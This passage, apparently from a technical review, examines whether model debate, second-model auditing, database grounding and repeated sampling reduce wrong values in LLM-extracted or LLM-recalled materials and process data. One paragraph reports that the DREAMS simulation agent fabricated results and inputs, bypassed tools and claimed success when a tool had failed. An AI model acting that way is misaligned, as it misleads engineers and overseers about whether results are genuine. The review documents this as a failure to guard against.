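The agents also tended to conform to the majority. Those that started in a correct majority ended the discussion with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30%, but in one group the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time. Such corrections were fairly rare but contributed the most to final accuracy. A debate is therefore most useful when its members can resist a wrong majority, which in this study depended mainly on how capable they were.

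#### Mixing model families

If copies of one model share mistakes, different models should have more to discuss. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites ReConcile, a 2024 study in which models from different families held a round-table discussion. Using different models improved results more than any other part of the method, whereas debate among copies of one model was not effective. Wu and colleagues also found a modest but consistent benefit from diversity, provided the group contained strong models.

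In the study by Wynn and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of a mixed group of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral above that of its first vote, from 57.8% to 63.4% on exam questions and from 86.8% to 90.2% on mathematics. But GPT-4o-mini alone got 82.6% of the exam questions and 93.2% of the mathematics problems right, so an engineer who knew which model was best would have done better to ask only that one.

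Adding a weaker model can also harm a strong group. A group of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent did slightly worse after debate on all three question sets. Mixing model families seems most useful when the models are similarly capable and it isn't clear which is best.

#### When the judge can't see the evidence

In another use of debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge that can't check the facts directly. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a design in which the debaters have a text that the judge can't see. They may quote from it, and a tool confirms that each quotation appears in the text. Each debater has an incentive to find passages that its opponent left out.

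According to Qian, a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that this kind of debate worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a source article and the judge couldn't. Results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no such advantage. This makes sense, because debaters who can read the article can give the judge information it lacks.

An engineer might be in the judge's position with a 600-page standard or a paper in a language they don't read. Two models with access to the document could argue over whether a clause applies, quoting passages that the engineer can look up. But two models recalling an alloy's conductivity from memory have no document to quote from.

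#### Debate at equal cost

The best evidence for debate at equal computing time comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, who tested copies of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They estimated the computing time each method needed, including the time to move data in and out of memory, and allowed each up to about 20 times what a single answer needs.

A single step-by-step answer was right 64.3% of the time. Repeated sampling did best with ten answers, at 68.7%, and debate did best with four agents and two rounds, at 70.0%. Pavlíček and colleagues describe this 1.3-point difference as within the study's stated uncertainty. The comparison may also favour debate slightly. Wunderlich and colleagues report the highest score for each method, and debate had more chances of a lucky result because it has two settings to vary (agents and rounds), while repeated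 sampling has one.

A related method called mixture-of-agents did better, at 71.4%. Several copies of the model answer the question, then further copies read all the answers and each write a new one. After one or more of these layers, a final copy combines the answers into one. Unlike debaters, the copies don't carry earlier rounds forward, so the text they read doesn't keep growing.

Debate improved with more agents, up to four. Adding rounds made no consistent difference, and the best results always came from two rounds. On average, extra computation helped most on harder questions. With 15 to 20 times the computation of a single answer, average accuracy across the methods rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on questions that the model usually got wrong, and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones.

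Another 2026 study, which Pavlíček and colleagues summarize, had less favourable results. The researchers gave one model and five multi-agent designs the same limit on reasoning tokens for questions that required combining several facts. The single model performed best or indistinguishably from the best, except when the researchers had heavily corrupted the supplied text. The two studies used different tasks and measured resource use differently, so their results don't contradict each other. Neither study shows a clear advantage for debate over repeated sampling or a longer single answer.

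### Does a structured hearing do better?

One objection to these tests is that the debates had little structure, and that models with separate roles and rules of evidence might do better. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this with a multi-role hearing they call a Tribunal. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. Every method received the same passages for each claim, some relevant and some written for other claims, and none could search for more.

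A hearing has four steps. An advocate proposes quotations that support or refute the claim, and a challenger separately looks for counter-evidence. Software confirms that each quotation appears in the passages. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing whether the proposer offered it as support or refutation, which protects it from anchoring. The software admits a finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no other rule blocks it. It then derives a verdict from the admitted findings, and if there are none, the hearing abstains.

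The researchers compared the hearing with a single judge, which read the passages and gave a verdict in one step, and with a vote of five readings by the same judge. This judge, unlike the hearing, could also answer that there was not enough information. The table gives the results with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, used in every role.

| | Right, of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
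|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Hearing alone | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Judge, with the hearing's verdict replacing the judge's when it reached one | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

The vote and the combined method each gained about three points and cost about five times as much as a single judge. The 95% interval was 0.3 to 6.7 points for the vote's gain and 0 to 6 points for the combined method's. Both gains are small compared with the effect of chance, since just reordering the passages, as the vote did, changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of the claims.

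The hearing alone did worse because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had got right. When the hearing did reach a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge. The scoring put the hearing at a disadvantage because it counted abstentions as "not enough information" and the hearing could almost never return a verdict of conflicting evidence. Used as a second opinion, the hearing corrected 16 of the judge's verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong. Hearings with other combinations of models were right on 153 to 164 claims.

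#### An auditor from another family

Using an auditor from another developer did not make a hearing's verdicts more reliable in a test by Pavlíček and colleagues. They took a hearing with a 27B Qwen model in every role and replaced its auditor with Google's Gemma 4 31B. The share of correct verdicts went from 79% to 77%. On claims that the 27B Qwen judge had got wrong, the hearing's verdict was also wrong in 32 of 59 cases with the Gemma auditor and in 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor. That difference is within the margin of error, but it is in the opposite direction from what one would expect with an independent auditor.

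The reason seems to be that the two models judged evidence the same way. When each judged alone, both were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Both often answered "not enough information", which probably explains most of the overlap. Errors were less similar between the two Qwen models of different sizes than between the Qwen and Gemma models of similar size.

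This caution also explains why the 27B Qwen judge was right on only 156 claims, 30 fewer than the smaller one. It answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, against 93 for the smaller judge. One claim said two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the same crime and sentence but did not name the men. The smaller judge accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, but the larger one didn't. The researchers developed the prompts with the smaller model, so a prompt written for the larger one might have narrowed the gap.

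The choice of auditor affected the result far more than the choice of proposers. Hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models proposed the quotations. The other roles can only suggest evidence, so the hearing works much like a second judge with the auditor's tendencies. An engineer who can choose only one model carefully should choose the auditor, and its record on similar evidence is a better guide than its size or developer.

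#### How the hearings handled numbers

In one of the two published cases that involve figures, the claim was that tourism accounts for 24% of Kenya's GDP. The passages gave 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three single judges, two from Qwen and the one from Gemma, correctly rejected the claim, but all six versions of the hearing abstained. In the version that the paper traces, both proposers quoted the right figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. The hearing still abstained because a rule in the software required the claim to state the period that the comparison covered, and this claim didn't.

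A rule like that makes sense, since an engineer would also want to know the temperature before comparing two conductivities. But a figure can be wrong under any reasonable conditions, and 24% was more than twice every value in the evidence. Under a strict rule, such an obvious error leads to an abstention, and the engineer then has to look up the figure.

The other case comes from a separate test, in which the researchers removed the relevant passages to see whether the methods would still reach a verdict. The small judge did so on 43 of the 300 claims and the hearing on 38. In this case, the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and an unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted that passage as evidence against the claim, the 9B auditor accepted it, and the hearing wrongly declared the claim refuted.

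The quotation was real, and three roles had interpreted it the same way, but it had only the number 365 in common with the claim. The same thing could happen with a conductivity from a paper about a different alloy. When the larger Qwen model acted as auditor, it rejected the quotation and the hearing ended in an abstention.

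## What have tests in materials and process engineering found?

Most tests in these fields give a model a scientific paper and ask it to extract data. This is easier than recalling a conductivity from memory, because the right answer is on the page. The models mostly copy real numbers, but they often attach them to the wrong material, sample or experiment. A second model catches some of these errors, but it is hard to say how many because few studies compared its verdicts with answers that people had prepared.

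### HalluMat and its 30% reduction

*HalluMat* (Vangala, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) tested answers that LLaMA-2 models, released by Meta in 2023, wrote from memory. The models answered 2,629 questions from materials science papers and textbooks, plus 640 reworded versions. The researchers took reference answers from peer-reviewed papers and from databases such as the Materials Project, which holds computed properties of materials.

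Their detector has four stages:

1. It looks for signs of guessing. The model answers the same question several times and reviews its own answer, and the detector looks for contradictions and widely spread token probabilities.
2. If the answer does badly in the first stage, the detector retrieves passages from sources such as Google Scholar and Wikipedia. A classifier then decides whether they support the answer, contradict it or do neither.
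3. It splits the answer into separate claims and links those with similar meanings. A claim with few links counts as a possible contradiction.
4. It combines the results into a reliability score. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination and one above 0.7 as factually correct.

No second language model reviews the first, so this is repeated sampling with a search added, not cross-model checking.

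The first stage assumes that a model's guesses change from one attempt to the next, which may not hold for numbers. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* asked each model the same questions ten times. When models without extra training predicted a band gap or a dielectric constant, their answers varied little even though the errors were large. On crystal classification and questions about how materials are related, their wrong answers varied much more. The researchers used a setting that reduces randomness on all the tasks, so it doesn't explain the difference.

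*HalluMat* claims a 30% reduction in hallucination rates compared with standard model outputs in its abstract, and a 30% improvement in factual reliability in its conclusion. But the paper only compares the original hallucination labels with the labels the detector recomputed for the same answers. Changing an answer's label from "high" to "medium" hallucination doesn't correct anything in the answer, so the 30% can't be read as the share of fabricated numbers that the method removed.

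The reference answers are independent of the method, but the labels are not fully so. Vangala and colleagues assigned the original labels by measuring how similar each answer was in meaning to its reference answer. The detector's last stage uses the same kind of similarity to the reference answer, so it relies on some of the information used to assign the labels. An engineer with a new question wouldn't have a reference answer to give the detector.

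Similarity of meaning is also a poor test of a number. The sentences "Cartridge brass has a conductivity of 120 W/m·K" and "Cartridge brass has a conductivity of 135 W/m·K" are almost identical, so the wrong one would probably get a high score. A correct answer could get a low score because its wording differs from the reference. Such low scores may be one reason the dataset labels about 72% of the answers as high hallucination and only 57 answers as low, although LLaMA-2 was also a weak model by current standards.

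The detector's accuracy was 82.2%, its precision 71.2% and its recall 62.03%. If these figures describe a yes-or-no test, only about 28% of the answers were hallucinations, which is hard to reconcile with the 72%. They may instead be averages over the three levels (low, medium and high), in which case 62% is not the share of hallucinations that the detector caught.

### What goes wrong when a model reads a paper?

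ChatExtract, which Polak and Morgan published in 2024, was an early method for reducing invented values in extracted data. According to the review *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* (2026), it extracts a material, a value and a unit from text, then checks them with follow-up questions. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction* (Schneider, Maitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with GPT-4, 90.8% of the values ChatExtract extracted were correct (precision), and it found 87.7% of the values in the papers (recall).

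*Agent-based Learning of Materials Datasets from Scientific Literature* (2023) describes Eunomia, an agent with a similar verification step. One of its tasks was to decide from a paper whether a porous crystal was stable in water. The agent could confuse this with stability under heat or mechanical load, so the verification step made it check its reasoning against the paper.

*Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025) later used follow-up questions to improve the extraction prompt itself. The researchers also applied a simple limit that needs no second model. They discarded any lattice constant (the repeat distance of a crystal) below 1 or above 10 ångströms, because such values probably came from unit conversion mistakes.

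Other systems assign the checking to a separate agent, which often runs on a different model, according to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026). In DIVE, several agents cross-check values read from figures in papers on hydrogen storage. The review reports that DIVE had 10% to 15% better accuracy and coverage than commercial models. DIVE's whole workflow differs from that of those models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the cross-checking contributed.

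Recent extraction systems seem to invent few values. *From Papers to Property Tables* compared extracted data with 11,967 reference values from 30 papers. Accuracy was above 90% for most papers, and the researchers noted a marked absence of invented experiments and implausible values. In one typical error, the system extracted a speed of 590 metres per second where the paper gave 594. Accuracy was lower when the data came mainly from figures or when the model had to extract more than about 500 values from one paper.

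*HUGO-CS* (2026) tested extraction of process data for cold spray, a coating method that fires metal powder at a surface fast enough to make it stick. The model extracted 77 experiments from the test papers, of which 69 matched records that people had prepared. It missed 11 of the 80 experiments in those records. Many of the eight unmatched experiments contained real measurements. In one paper, for example, the model listed the tensile and hardness results as separate experiments although they shared processing conditions. In another, it reported strengths from earlier work that the paper only summarized.

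A checker that only verifies that a number appears in the paper will miss errors like these. It must also verify that the number belongs to the stated material, sample and conditions.

Many tests also make the task easier than it is in practice, for example by giving the model cleaned-up text. *The Reliability Gap in Agentic Evidence Verification for Materials Science* (2026) tested general-purpose agents under more realistic conditions, using 200 papers from SuperCon, a database of superconducting materials. In one task, agents extracted several properties from the original PDFs, including their figures and tables. In the other, they searched the live web for earlier reports about a material, and the test included verifying negative results.

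The agents often found the right material or property but could not reliably extract the exact value or support it with a valid source. An engineer can't use a wrong citation to confirm a correct value, but a test that checks only the value will count the answer as a success.

Other benchmarks suggest that scores above 90% are not typical of all chemical data. *Benchmarking Agentic Systems in Automated Scientific Information Extraction with ChemX* used ten expert-validated datasets covering nanomaterials and small molecules, and found that existing agents performed poorly. *ComProScanner* (2025), a multi-agent system that extracts compositions and properties, had an overall accuracy of 0.82 with its best model. These studies used different data and scoring, so their results can't be used to rank the systems.

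### Can a second model audit extracted data?

In *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, Wenjian Lu (2026) used two models to check data that a third had extracted. The extractor, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, read 26,184 papers and proposed 19,576 records, of which 8,076 named a material that isn't a superconductor. Software filtered the rest, for example by requiring a matching quotation from the paper, and merged duplicates, leaving 3,137.

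Lu reports that the software rejected 659,252 individual values, nearly all because they had no matching quotation. This total is not a count of fabricated numbers, because 19,576 records with up to ten properties each could hold at most 195,760 values. It must include something else, perhaps properties for which the model found nothing.

Two DeepSeek models then audited 500 of the surviving records. Each model read the whole paper and checked whether the value was in the text, whether the text was about the named material, and whether the value was measured or calculated. They needed the whole paper because a model that sees only the quoted sentence will reject a correct record if the paper names the material elsewhere.

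The smaller judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, confirmed both the value and the material in 93.4% of the records, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 91.8%. According to the paper's breakdown, they reached the same verdict on 480 records, although the figure in its text is 470. V4-Pro rejected 27 of the 33 records that Flash rejected, compared with about three if their verdicts had been independent. Some of this overlap is expected if both judges are competent, but two models from one developer may also accept the same errors. Lu acknowledges that their agreement doesn't guarantee the records are correct.

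The 93.4% is a pass rate, and it could be higher or lower than the share of records that are actually right. If the judge's recall is *R* and its false-alarm rate is *F*, then a rejection rate of 6.6% implies that

share of wrong records = (0.066 − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

The audit did not measure *R* or *F*. The table shows how much the result depends on them, using invented values for both.

| Judge's recall | Judge's false-alarm rate | Implied share of wrong records |
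|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 3% |
| 60% | 2% | 8% |
| 30% | 1% | 19% |

Lu examined the 33 rejected records by hand and found some clear errors. One record listed 6.5 K as the transition temperature of an iron selenide film, meaning that the film should superconduct below 6.5 K. According to the source sentence, the films were not superconducting down to 6.5 K. Reading rejected records can reveal false alarms, but estimating recall also requires someone to read a sample of the accepted ones.

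At least two serious errors remained in the database. One record gives a transition temperature of 175 K for a cuprate, a copper-based superconductor, but the number came from a scaling calculation. Another gives 109 K for ordinary iron selenide, which superconducts only below about 8 K. The 109 K figure is for a layer one unit cell thick on another material. Earlier in the paper, Lu uses the iron selenide error as an example of what one of the software checks prevents.

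On the third question, Flash identified 38 values as calculated, but the database had recorded 15 of them as measured. Predictions are most common among the highest temperatures, which someone searching for the best superconductor would see first. The database itself marks 41% of the records at or above 250 K as predictions. Presenting a prediction as a measurement could mislead a designer as badly as a fabricated number would, even though the prediction does appear in a paper.

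#### A judge compared with human reference data

*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) compared a model judge with a reference set prepared by people. The task was to extract experiments that used catalysts to break down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. The reference set contained 295 experiments from 24 papers. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted 296 records, and GPT-OSS-120B judged them without access to the reference set. A rule-based program graded the same records against the reference set.

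The judge and the program agreed on 242 of the 259 records (93.4%) that had a direct counterpart in the reference set, but on only 245 of all 296 records (82.8%). They therefore agreed on just three of the 37 records without a counterpart, and both rejected all three. The judge presumably accepted most of the other 34.

Some of those 34 may be real experiments that the people preparing the reference set left out or described differently. But an invented experiment would also have no counterpart there, so a reliable judge matters most for these records. The paper concludes that people still have to assess the judge's verdicts.

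Even 93.4% agreement doesn't show that the judge is good at finding errors. If 95% of the matched records were right, a judge that accepted every record would agree with the reference grader 95% of the time without catching a single error.

*MOF-VERIFY* (2026) uses stricter rules for checking claims about metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. It answers yes or no only if it recognizes the source of the evidence, the source passes its checks, trusted sources don't contradict one another, and any calculation it relies on is valid. Otherwise it abstains. A rule like this could stop a judge from accepting a record just because nothing contradicts it, but the judge would also abstain more often.

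#### Repeating the extraction

Repeating the extraction can also find data that a single run misses. In *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026), GPT-5.4 searched papers to find which candidate materials were already known to be superconductors or non-superconductors. Three separate runs were right on 143, 144 and 145 of 158 cases. Combining their findings raised this to 154.

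The researchers checked every material GPT-5.4 identified as a superconductor. This check matters because combining runs also combines their false claims. They had Claude Opus 4.6 review the cases GPT-5.4 left unverified, but the increase to 154 came from repeated runs of GPT-5.4, not from Claude.

All three runs missed the same four superconductors, mainly because the papers and the reference files described the same crystal in different ways and GPT-5.4 failed to match the descriptions. More runs probably wouldn't have helped much with this problem.

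### Do models improve when they see one another's extractions?

Schneider and colleagues asked three models to report the same paper's inputs, outputs, amount of data, type of problem, and machine-learning methods and their accuracy. They then showed each model the other two models' answers and let it revise its own. The researchers read the paper independently and agreed on reference answers.

They scored completeness, correctness and compliance with the instructions from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores before and after the models saw one another's answers.

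| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | ChatGPT-5 Auto | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 1.00 → 0.60 |
| Completeness | 0.80 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.80 → 0.67 |
| Correctness | 1.00 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.87 → 1.00 |

ChatGPT and Gemini corrected their errors, but Claude, which had made none, became slightly less accurate. The paper concludes that correctness improved for all three models, which contradicts its own results.

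The test is too small to support a general conclusion. It used a single paper, and one error lowered ChatGPT's correctness score by 0.07, so Gemini's gain amounts to about two corrected items. The test also had no control in which the models revised their answers without seeing other models' answers. In the experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, that kind of separate revision did better than debate. The paper the models read was about machine learning, so the test did not measure how accurately they extract material properties.

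### What about process design?

The PET and cold-spray studies are the closest of these to process engineering, but both tested whether a model copied data correctly from papers. Many numbers in a process design come from calculations and assumptions instead. The flow rates and temperatures in a flowsheet must balance across the plant, and the size of a heat exchanger depends on several properties and a safety margin. A hazard and operability study, in which engineers examine how a plant could deviate from its intended operation, depends even more on judgement.

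None of these studies compares one model with cross-model checking on process design numbers. A fair trial would run the same generator, with and without a checker, on design problems with known answers, and count both the wrong numbers that remained and the correct numbers the checker changed. It would also need a single-model control that used the same amount of computation.

Ratings of whole answers can't replace such a trial. In *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (2026), specialists assessed how well six systems answered questions about the scientific literature on cuprate superconductors. Experts can notice missing context and poor reasoning that an automatic comparison of numbers would miss. But they may still give a good rating to a clear and thorough answer that contains one wrong figure, and the quality of the rest doesn't make up for an error in something like the wall thickness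 of a pressure vessel.

A simulation agent gives a better idea of what can go wrong in a design calculation. University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* lists recurring failures in an early version of DREAMS, which runs materials simulations on its own. It sometimes made up a final result, or an input that a later step used. It also worked out results itself instead of running the proper tool, and reported success when a tool had reported failure.

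A second model that reads only the final report may miss all of these. An invented value is much easier to find if the checker can also see what each tool received and returned.

### Why does a tested pair of models need testing again?

Developers sometimes change a model without changing the name users see. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* measured the effect by giving four GPT models the same test several times over 18 months, with data up to December 2025. The models had to predict band gaps from chemical formulas. A band gap is the energy, in electronvolts (eV), that an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. The table shows each model's average root-mean-square error and the largest difference between that average and any single test result.

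| Model | Average error | Largest deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| A GPT model with extra training on band gaps | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

For GPT-4o, 43% is about 0.8 eV. The researchers traced this change to 20 November 2024, when OpenAI changed the model version their software was using, which shows that a test result can go out of date within a day. The smaller variations may be partly random. These models are now old, and the study tracked only one task, so the percentages can't be used to predict how much a current model will vary on process data.

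Updating either model in a pair can change how well the check works, and even an improvement to one model can make the result worse. In the example in the first section, a checker that caught 60% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct numbers reduced the share of wrong numbers from 20% to 10%.

Suppose an update brings the generator down to 150 wrong numbers in 1,000, but the remaining errors are more plausible and the checker catches only 30% of them. Of the 870 numbers that pass, 105, or 12%, are wrong. The engineer accepts more wrong numbers than before, even though the generator has improved and the checker hasn't changed. These figures are invented, but Zhou and colleagues found that checkers catch a smaller share of errors from stronger generators.

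An update could also make the two models' errors more alike, for example if both developers add the same papers to their training data. Testing each model separately would not reveal this, so the engineer has to repeat the test on the pair. A system that combines several models, such as Rozum, needs retesting whenever any of them changes.

The new test should also use the kind of data the engineer needs. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* found that a model's performance on one materials task didn't reliably predict its performance on another, so good results on band gaps are weak evidence of accuracy on viscosities or heat capacities. The researchers recommend recording the exact model version and the date of every test. They suggest open models for work that needs stable results over a long period, because an engineer can keep a copy that no developer can update.

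## What do databases, physical laws and calculation add to the check?

A second model can flag a figure as doubtful, but it can't reliably correct the figure if it never learned the right value. A grounded check compares the figure with something no language model generated, such as a database record. When the two differ, the record also supplies the correction.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this in chemistry and materials. It used three databases: PubChem (which lists chemical compounds), the Materials Project, and CCCBDB (a collection of molecular data run by the US standards institute NIST). HalluMat also used sources outside the model, but it retrieved passages of text.

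### How the loop works

Four models answered 528 questions, three times each. The questions fixed the conditions that the answer depends on, such as which crystal form of a material was meant. The software then put each answer through a loop:

1. It searches the text for chemical formulas, space groups (labels for a crystal's symmetry) and values with units, and attaches each one to the nearest compound name.
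2. It compares each claim with a reference. A formula has to match exactly. A formation energy, which is the energy change per atom when a compound forms from its elements, passes if it is within a set tolerance (0.15 eV per atom or 25%).
3. If a claim fails, the software gives the model the reference value.
4. The model answers again with that value in front of it. If nothing failed, the first answer stands.

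The software uses fixed rules to extract and compare claims, so the same text always gets the same verdict, and an engineer can trace a flag to the record behind it. It starts with the check that takes the least computation. About 41% of the checkable claims needed only a check of how the formula was written, 49% needed a lookup of the compound's identity, and 10% needed a table of property values. A quantum-mechanical calculation was available as a last resort, but no claim needed it.

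### Which models gained?

Among formulas the software could read, the share that were wrong fell from 22% to 4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two open-weight models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, whose trained parameters are public. The table gives net corrections, meaning wrong answers fixed minus right answers made wrong.

| | Wrong formulas, before → after | Net corrections, formulas | Net corrections, formation energies |
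|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% → 8% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 0% | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% → 2% | 23 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% → 1% | 58 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 had almost no wrong formulas to fix. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller closed model, got half its formulas wrong but gained nothing, because it wrote them with subscript characters, as in C₉H₈O₄, which the software couldn't read. A model therefore gains from the loop only if it makes errors and writes its formulas in a form the software can read.

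A second test supports this explanation. The researchers applied the same loop to the half-lives of 63 isotopes, a subject on which the closed models do make errors. Correct answers rose from 81% to 91% overall, and from 44% to 76% for superheavy and exotic isotopes. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 88% to 99% and GPT-5.5 from 82% to 93%, although Polat and colleagues treat those two gains as suggestive because they aren't statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

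The 4% doesn't include any database errors the loop passed on, because the databases that supplied the corrections also supplied the answer key. It also leaves out answers in which the software found no formula. If those count as failures, the loop failed 25% of the time, mostly because the software found no formula.

### Is it better to look everything up first?

The alternative to the loop is to give the model the database record before it answers. Polat and colleagues report that this failed on 43% of the formula questions when unreadable answers count as failures, compared with 25% for the loop. But 65% of the unreadable answers contained the right formula in a pattern that the software didn't recognize, and an engineer reading them would have found it.

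A more realistic version, described in the supplement, searched PubChem for each compound by name and gave the result to the model. Of the readable formulas, 0.2% were wrong, and 4.8% of the answers were unreadable, so about 5% failed in total. Looking up a compound first therefore worked much better than the loop when PubChem had a record for it.

The paper's claim of 3.2 times fewer retrievals also matters less than it seems. That figure appears to count how often the model receives a record, but the software has to consult the database to check a formula whether or not it shows the model the result.

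Name lookup worked much less well for crystals than for molecules. The search found all 141 molecules, but only 27 of the 127 crystals in the space-group questions and 23 of the 101 materials in the formation-energy questions. When it found a crystal, it returned the most stable form with that composition, which isn't always the one in the question. For rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, it returned space group 141 instead of 136. The loop avoids this mistake by matching records to the named form, but it didn't improve the space-group answers either, because it corrected five and made seven correct ones wrong.

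### The error-reduction identity

Polat and colleagues put the effect of the loop into one equation. It covers the claims that the software could read both with and without correction, and it uses these quantities:

- *e0* is the share of claims that are wrong before correction, and *e1* the share that are wrong afterwards.
- *rd* is the detection recall, the share of wrong claims that the software flags while the loop is running.
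- *rp* is the repair success, the share of flagged wrong claims that become right once the model has the reference value.
- *φ* is the false-alarm rate, the share of right claims that the software flags.
- *ρ* is the break rate, the share of those falsely flagged claims that the model then changes to a wrong value.

A claim can be wrong at the end for two reasons. It may have been wrong from the start, and the loop didn't fix it. The loop fixes a wrong claim only if it both flags and repairs it, which has a chance of *rd* × *rp*, so the errors that survive make up *e0* × (1 − *rd* × *rp*) of all claims. Or the claim may have been right, and the loop flagged it and broke it. Right claims have a share of 1 − *e0*, so this adds (1 − *e0*) × *φ* × *ρ*. Together,

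*e1* = *e0*(1 − *rd* × *rp*) + (1 − *e0*)*φρ*.

For formulas, *e0* was 0.22, *rd* was 0.82 and *rp* was 0.97. Of 1,000 formulas, 220 start out wrong. The software flags about 180 of them and the model corrects 175, which leaves 45. Neglecting the second term, which is the harm done to right answers, gives

*e1* = 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045,

or 4.5%, close to the measured 4%.

The close match is partly luck. Only 80% of the wrong formulas should have become right (0.82 × 0.97), or about 78 of the 98 in the uncorrected run. The supplement counts 86. It also counts six right formulas that became wrong, which the calculation leaves out. The eight extra corrections and the six broken formulas nearly cancel. (The per-model figures in the table above add up to 82 net corrections, while the supplement gives 80.)

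The equation is still useful for deciding what to improve. Repair success was between 80% and 97% for every type of claim, but detection recall ranged from 19% to 94%. Formation energies had the lowest recall (*rd* = 0.19) and an initial error rate of 31% (*e0* = 0.31). If the model repairs 90% of flagged errors, the equation gives a final error rate (*e1*) of about 26%. Perfect repair would lower that only to 25%, but raising recall to 82%, the level for formulas, would lower it to 8%. Qwen had the most room for improvement, with 59% of its formation energies wrong, but the software caught none of its 57 errors during the loop.

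The measured error rate for formation energies fell from 31% to 24%, slightly more than the equation predicts. The loop can't have produced all of this improvement, because 45 of the 116 errors made without correction became right, but the software flagged only 19% of the 116, or about 22. The comparison was between a single run without the loop and the majority result of three runs with it, so some of the improvement probably came from repeated sampling.

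### What happens without outside facts?

Polat and colleagues also had the models criticize and revise their own answers without any reference data. The error rate for formation energies rose from 31% to 38%, because the models corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong. The error rates for formulas and space groups changed by at most one percentage point.

Some of that rise may come from the software misreading a typographic minus sign that models sometimes write, since formation energies are usually negative. The researchers noticed that this problem affected about a quarter of the answers in a related method, but they did not regrade the self-critique answers.

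That related method, Chain-of-Verification, has the model write questions about its own claims, answer them separately and then revise. It used four model calls per question and did little better. Wrong formulas fell from 21.7% to 18.8%, and wrong formation energies from 31.3% to 29.5% once the minus signs were read correctly.

#### Disagreement among repeated samples

Another check was to ask the same model eight times and flag a claim if no value appeared in more than a quarter of the answers. On rare compounds, this caught 86% of the wrong formulas. The most common formula typically made up only about a fifth of the answers, so the models were guessing afresh each time rather than repeating a learned mistake. But the right formula wasn't among the guesses, so the software could use the disagreement to flag an error but not to correct it.

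The researchers then added this signal to the loop for formation energies that the database check had missed. Recall rose from 19% to about 95%, but accuracy didn't improve. With Claude Sonnet 5, the signal flagged 94% of all answers and also 94% of the right ones, so a flag didn't help identify the wrong ones. The model also had no reference value when it tried again, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the second attempt.

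Repeated sampling was more useful for choosing an answer. Ranking eight answers and keeping the best left 21% of formation energies wrong, compared with 24% for the loop. If a value was in the training data but the model reproduces it unreliably, it may well appear once in eight attempts. Sampling eight answers took eight times as many model calls as a single answer, while the loop took 1.75 times as many.

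#### A model judge against a database

The supplement also includes a strong reasoning model that judged the claims without tools, much like the reviewers in the earlier section on second models. The table compares it with the database check and with disagreement among the eight answers, measured by exact value and by meaning.

| | Formulas, precision / recall | Formation energies, precision / recall | Space groups, precision / recall |
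|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 51% / 92% | 55% / 31% | 20% / 69% |
| Model judge | 86% / 71% | 53% / 53% | 67% / 38% |
| Disagreement between answers | 40% / 85% | 36% / 67% | 17% / 17% |
| Disagreement in meaning | 31% / 93% | 51% / 57% | 27% / 20% |

These figures come from stored answers. Recall was lower in the live loop (82% instead of 92% for formulas) because the model had to write a claim that the software could find again.

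The judge did well on formulas, catching 71% of the errors. Its precision implies that it flagged only about 3% of the correct formulas, compared with about 25% for the database check. However, about 8% of the formulas the judge passed were wrong, compared with about 3% for the database check. An engineer who has to follow up flags by hand might reasonably prefer the judge, which would flag 18% of the formulas instead of 39%. But the database check supplies the correct formula with the flag, so most of the follow-up is already done.

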